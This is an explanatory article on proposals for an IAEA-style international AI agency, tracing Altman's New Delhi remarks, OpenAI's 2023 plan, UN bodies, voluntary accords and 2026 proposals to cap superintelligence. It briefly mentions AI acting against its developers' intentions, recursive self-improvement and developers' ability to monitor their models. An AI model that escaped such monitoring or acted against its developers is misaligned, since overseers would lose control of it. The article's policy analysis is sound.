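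### Whether there is time

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA began work in July 1957. If an AI agency took as long, counting from Altman's keynote, it would open in October 2029, well after his "couple of years". Even then it would be weak, as the IAEA was at first. The treaty that gave the IAEA most of its inspection work took effect only in 1970, and the agency strengthened its rules in 1997, after inspectors found that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them.

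Much of the work can begin before there is a treaty. In its May 2023 post, OpenAI suggested that companies first adopt parts of the future rules voluntarily, and that individual countries then put them into law. Inspectors could practise at willing companies, and chipmakers could start keeping better records. Governments could also begin with a few countries, since most of the relevant chips and companies are in a few places. Starting early would save years, but only if the most important governments wanted to do it.

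### From OpenAI's 2023 proposal to New Delhi

Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had proposed this kind of agency in much more detail in that 2023 post. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for safety, and restrict how widely companies released their models. It would also track computing power and energy use. They wanted it to concentrate on threats to humanity's survival and let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say.

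The 2023 post also suggested that the leading developers could agree on a maximum yearly rate of progress, or that governments could set up a joint project for them to join. Models below the threshold would need no licence or audit.

In New Delhi, Altman reduced the idea to a single sentence. He mentioned coordination and a fast response, but not inspections, audits or a threshold. His words could describe anything from an emergency telephone line to a body that can shut down a data centre. The new part was speed, which the IAEA is poorly designed to provide, because its board has to agree before it can refer a country to the Security Council, which may then argue for months.

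He also placed the sentence at the end of a speech about spreading AI widely instead of centralising it. Two months later, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) again described a choice about whether a small group would hold power in the future.

These positions are compatible if the agency only inspects. The IAEA doesn't own bombs, and an AI agency would not need its own superintelligence. Many companies could build and sell AI under common rules, and people everywhere could use it. The 2023 threshold was meant to produce this result by strictly controlling the few most powerful systems and leaving the rest free.

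The compromise gets harder to maintain as training methods improve. If a small company can train a dangerous model in 2030 with the computing power that a tech giant needs today, the agency must either inspect small companies or let the model spread. One draft treaty in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison already requires monitoring of any group with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which fit in two servers. In 2023, Altman and his colleagues warned that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime". Enforcing a low enough threshold would require similar surveillance.

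Altman had also accepted in the keynote that very capable biological models would be openly available. That may be realistic, but it means he had given up on having an agency control some dangerous models. An IAEA for AI would then cover the largest systems, and public health services would have to deal with much of the rest.

### The official response

Altman's proposal had no visible effect on the summit's outcome. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which supports cooperation on safe and widely available AI but is not binding. It did not create an inspectorate or limit AI training. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

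In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who summarise the evidence on AI, rather like the UN's climate panel. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting where governments and others discuss policy. These bodies might help countries agree on what the dangers are, but neither resembles the IAEA, because neither has the right to enter a data centre.

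### From the July letter to the White House accord

Pressure for limits grew inside the companies that summer. In July, 1,134 employees signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). They asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This was more modest than asking for an agency, but an agency would need those tools.

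In September OpenAI proposed international standards for classifying, tracking and reporting cases in which AI acts against its developers' intentions. Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*, reports that OpenAI wanted national AI safety institutes to help set these standards through a US government centre. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, describes the plan as a US-led coalition. The US government would find such a coalition easier to accept than a UN agency, but the Chinese government probably would not.

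Two days later Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he asked for international standards, "accurate and speedy" incident reports and secure channels for sharing them. Amodei, speaking by video, also asked for global cooperation. Both companies had released new models in the week since their chief executives called for a slower pace.

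UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for coordinated action the week before, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI's Sam Altman to Brief UNSC Amid Growing Calls for AI Safeguards* (2026). But the day before Altman's speech, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. He said America was far ahead of China and intended to stay there.

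Curi reports that Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng had nevertheless just discussed something narrower, a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Neither country would have to admit inspectors, so the system is much more likely to happen than an agency. It would also provide some of the quick response that Altman had asked for in New Delhi.

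On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the accord contains less than its name suggests. Reuters reports that the companies have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The accord is voluntary and covers only American companies, so it mostly corresponds to the first step in OpenAI's 2023 plan.

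### Altman's three scenarios

In October Altman described three possible futures to OpenAI's employees, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. 龙's Chinese summary, *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, gives the details.

Altman preferred the first, an international body like the IAEA that would enforce safety standards. He called the second the "Demis" plan, after an idea Demis Hassabis had about ten years ago. The main AI companies would in effect merge into an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and supply new models to the participating countries. In the third, which he named after Eliezer Yudkowsky, the first company to achieve recursive self-improvement would use its wealth to deprive everyone else of computing power. Altman called it obviously bad and said he had included it for completeness.

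Altman's preference for an inspectorate fits what he said in New Delhi. An inspectorate would leave several companies competing, while a merger would put the strongest AI in one place, even if many countries shared it. He explained his opposition to a single superintelligence again at the end of the month, in Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*. An inspectorate also suits his business, because OpenAI would remain an independent company.

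Altman told the employees that OpenAI had to decide within a year which plan to support. He also admitted that the first two plans needed large-scale coordination, and that for now OpenAI could not let its competitors gain on it. This is hard to reconcile with his statement to the Security Council three weeks earlier that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. He could believe both if he meant that OpenAI can take a short pause but not a long one, and an agency would be most useful for a long pause.

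OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were preparing a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to open by early 2027. It would support independent evaluators working inside each company and set rules for reporting incidents. According to 龙, the companies still disagreed about whether it should test models itself or leave that to others. It is the nearest thing to Altman's agency that anyone is building, but it would supervise the same companies that are founding it.

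### Limits on superintelligence

Amodei and Altman both published proposals on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined US legislation that would require risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

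A few hours later, Altman and Brockman replied with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a broader proposal with far less detail about how it would be carried out. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future.

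Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) adds that they did not mention governments. In 2023 the same two men wanted an international authority with the power to inspect.

OpenAI did suggest a way to measure progress, called perplexity. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and perplexity measures how well it predicts a piece of real text:

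perplexity = 1 / (geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct tokens)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one in two, perplexity falls to 2, so lower is better. Perplexity takes little computation and changes smoothly as models improve.

Perplexity would make a poor legal limit by itself. Jakub Pachocki, who proposed it, acknowledges that it is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from letting a model reason before it answers. OpenAI's published scores were also measured on its private code, so outsiders can't check them. And people are much worse than language models at guessing the next token, which perplexity measures, so it can't show how far a model exceeds people at science or management. OpenAI would use other tests too, and wants the first threshold to depend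 on whether developers can still monitor what their models do.

Altman returned to the role of governments in his a16z podcast interview of 6 December. According to Sanders, he said that they would need to limit how intelligent models become relative to people. He was not very confident that "full RSI" would go well for people, and wanted limits on "how fast and how far that is allowed to go". He added that the limits need not be permanent, because he expects people to get smarter.

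He considered such limits more important than letting everybody use a new model before its developer uses it for automated research. He was probably referring to Amodei's waiting period, which would be much easier to verify. An inspector would need to know only when a model was ready and whether research agents had used it before the permitted date. To enforce Altman's limit, the inspector would also have to measure how fast AI was improving itself, and the companies have not yet agreed how to do that.
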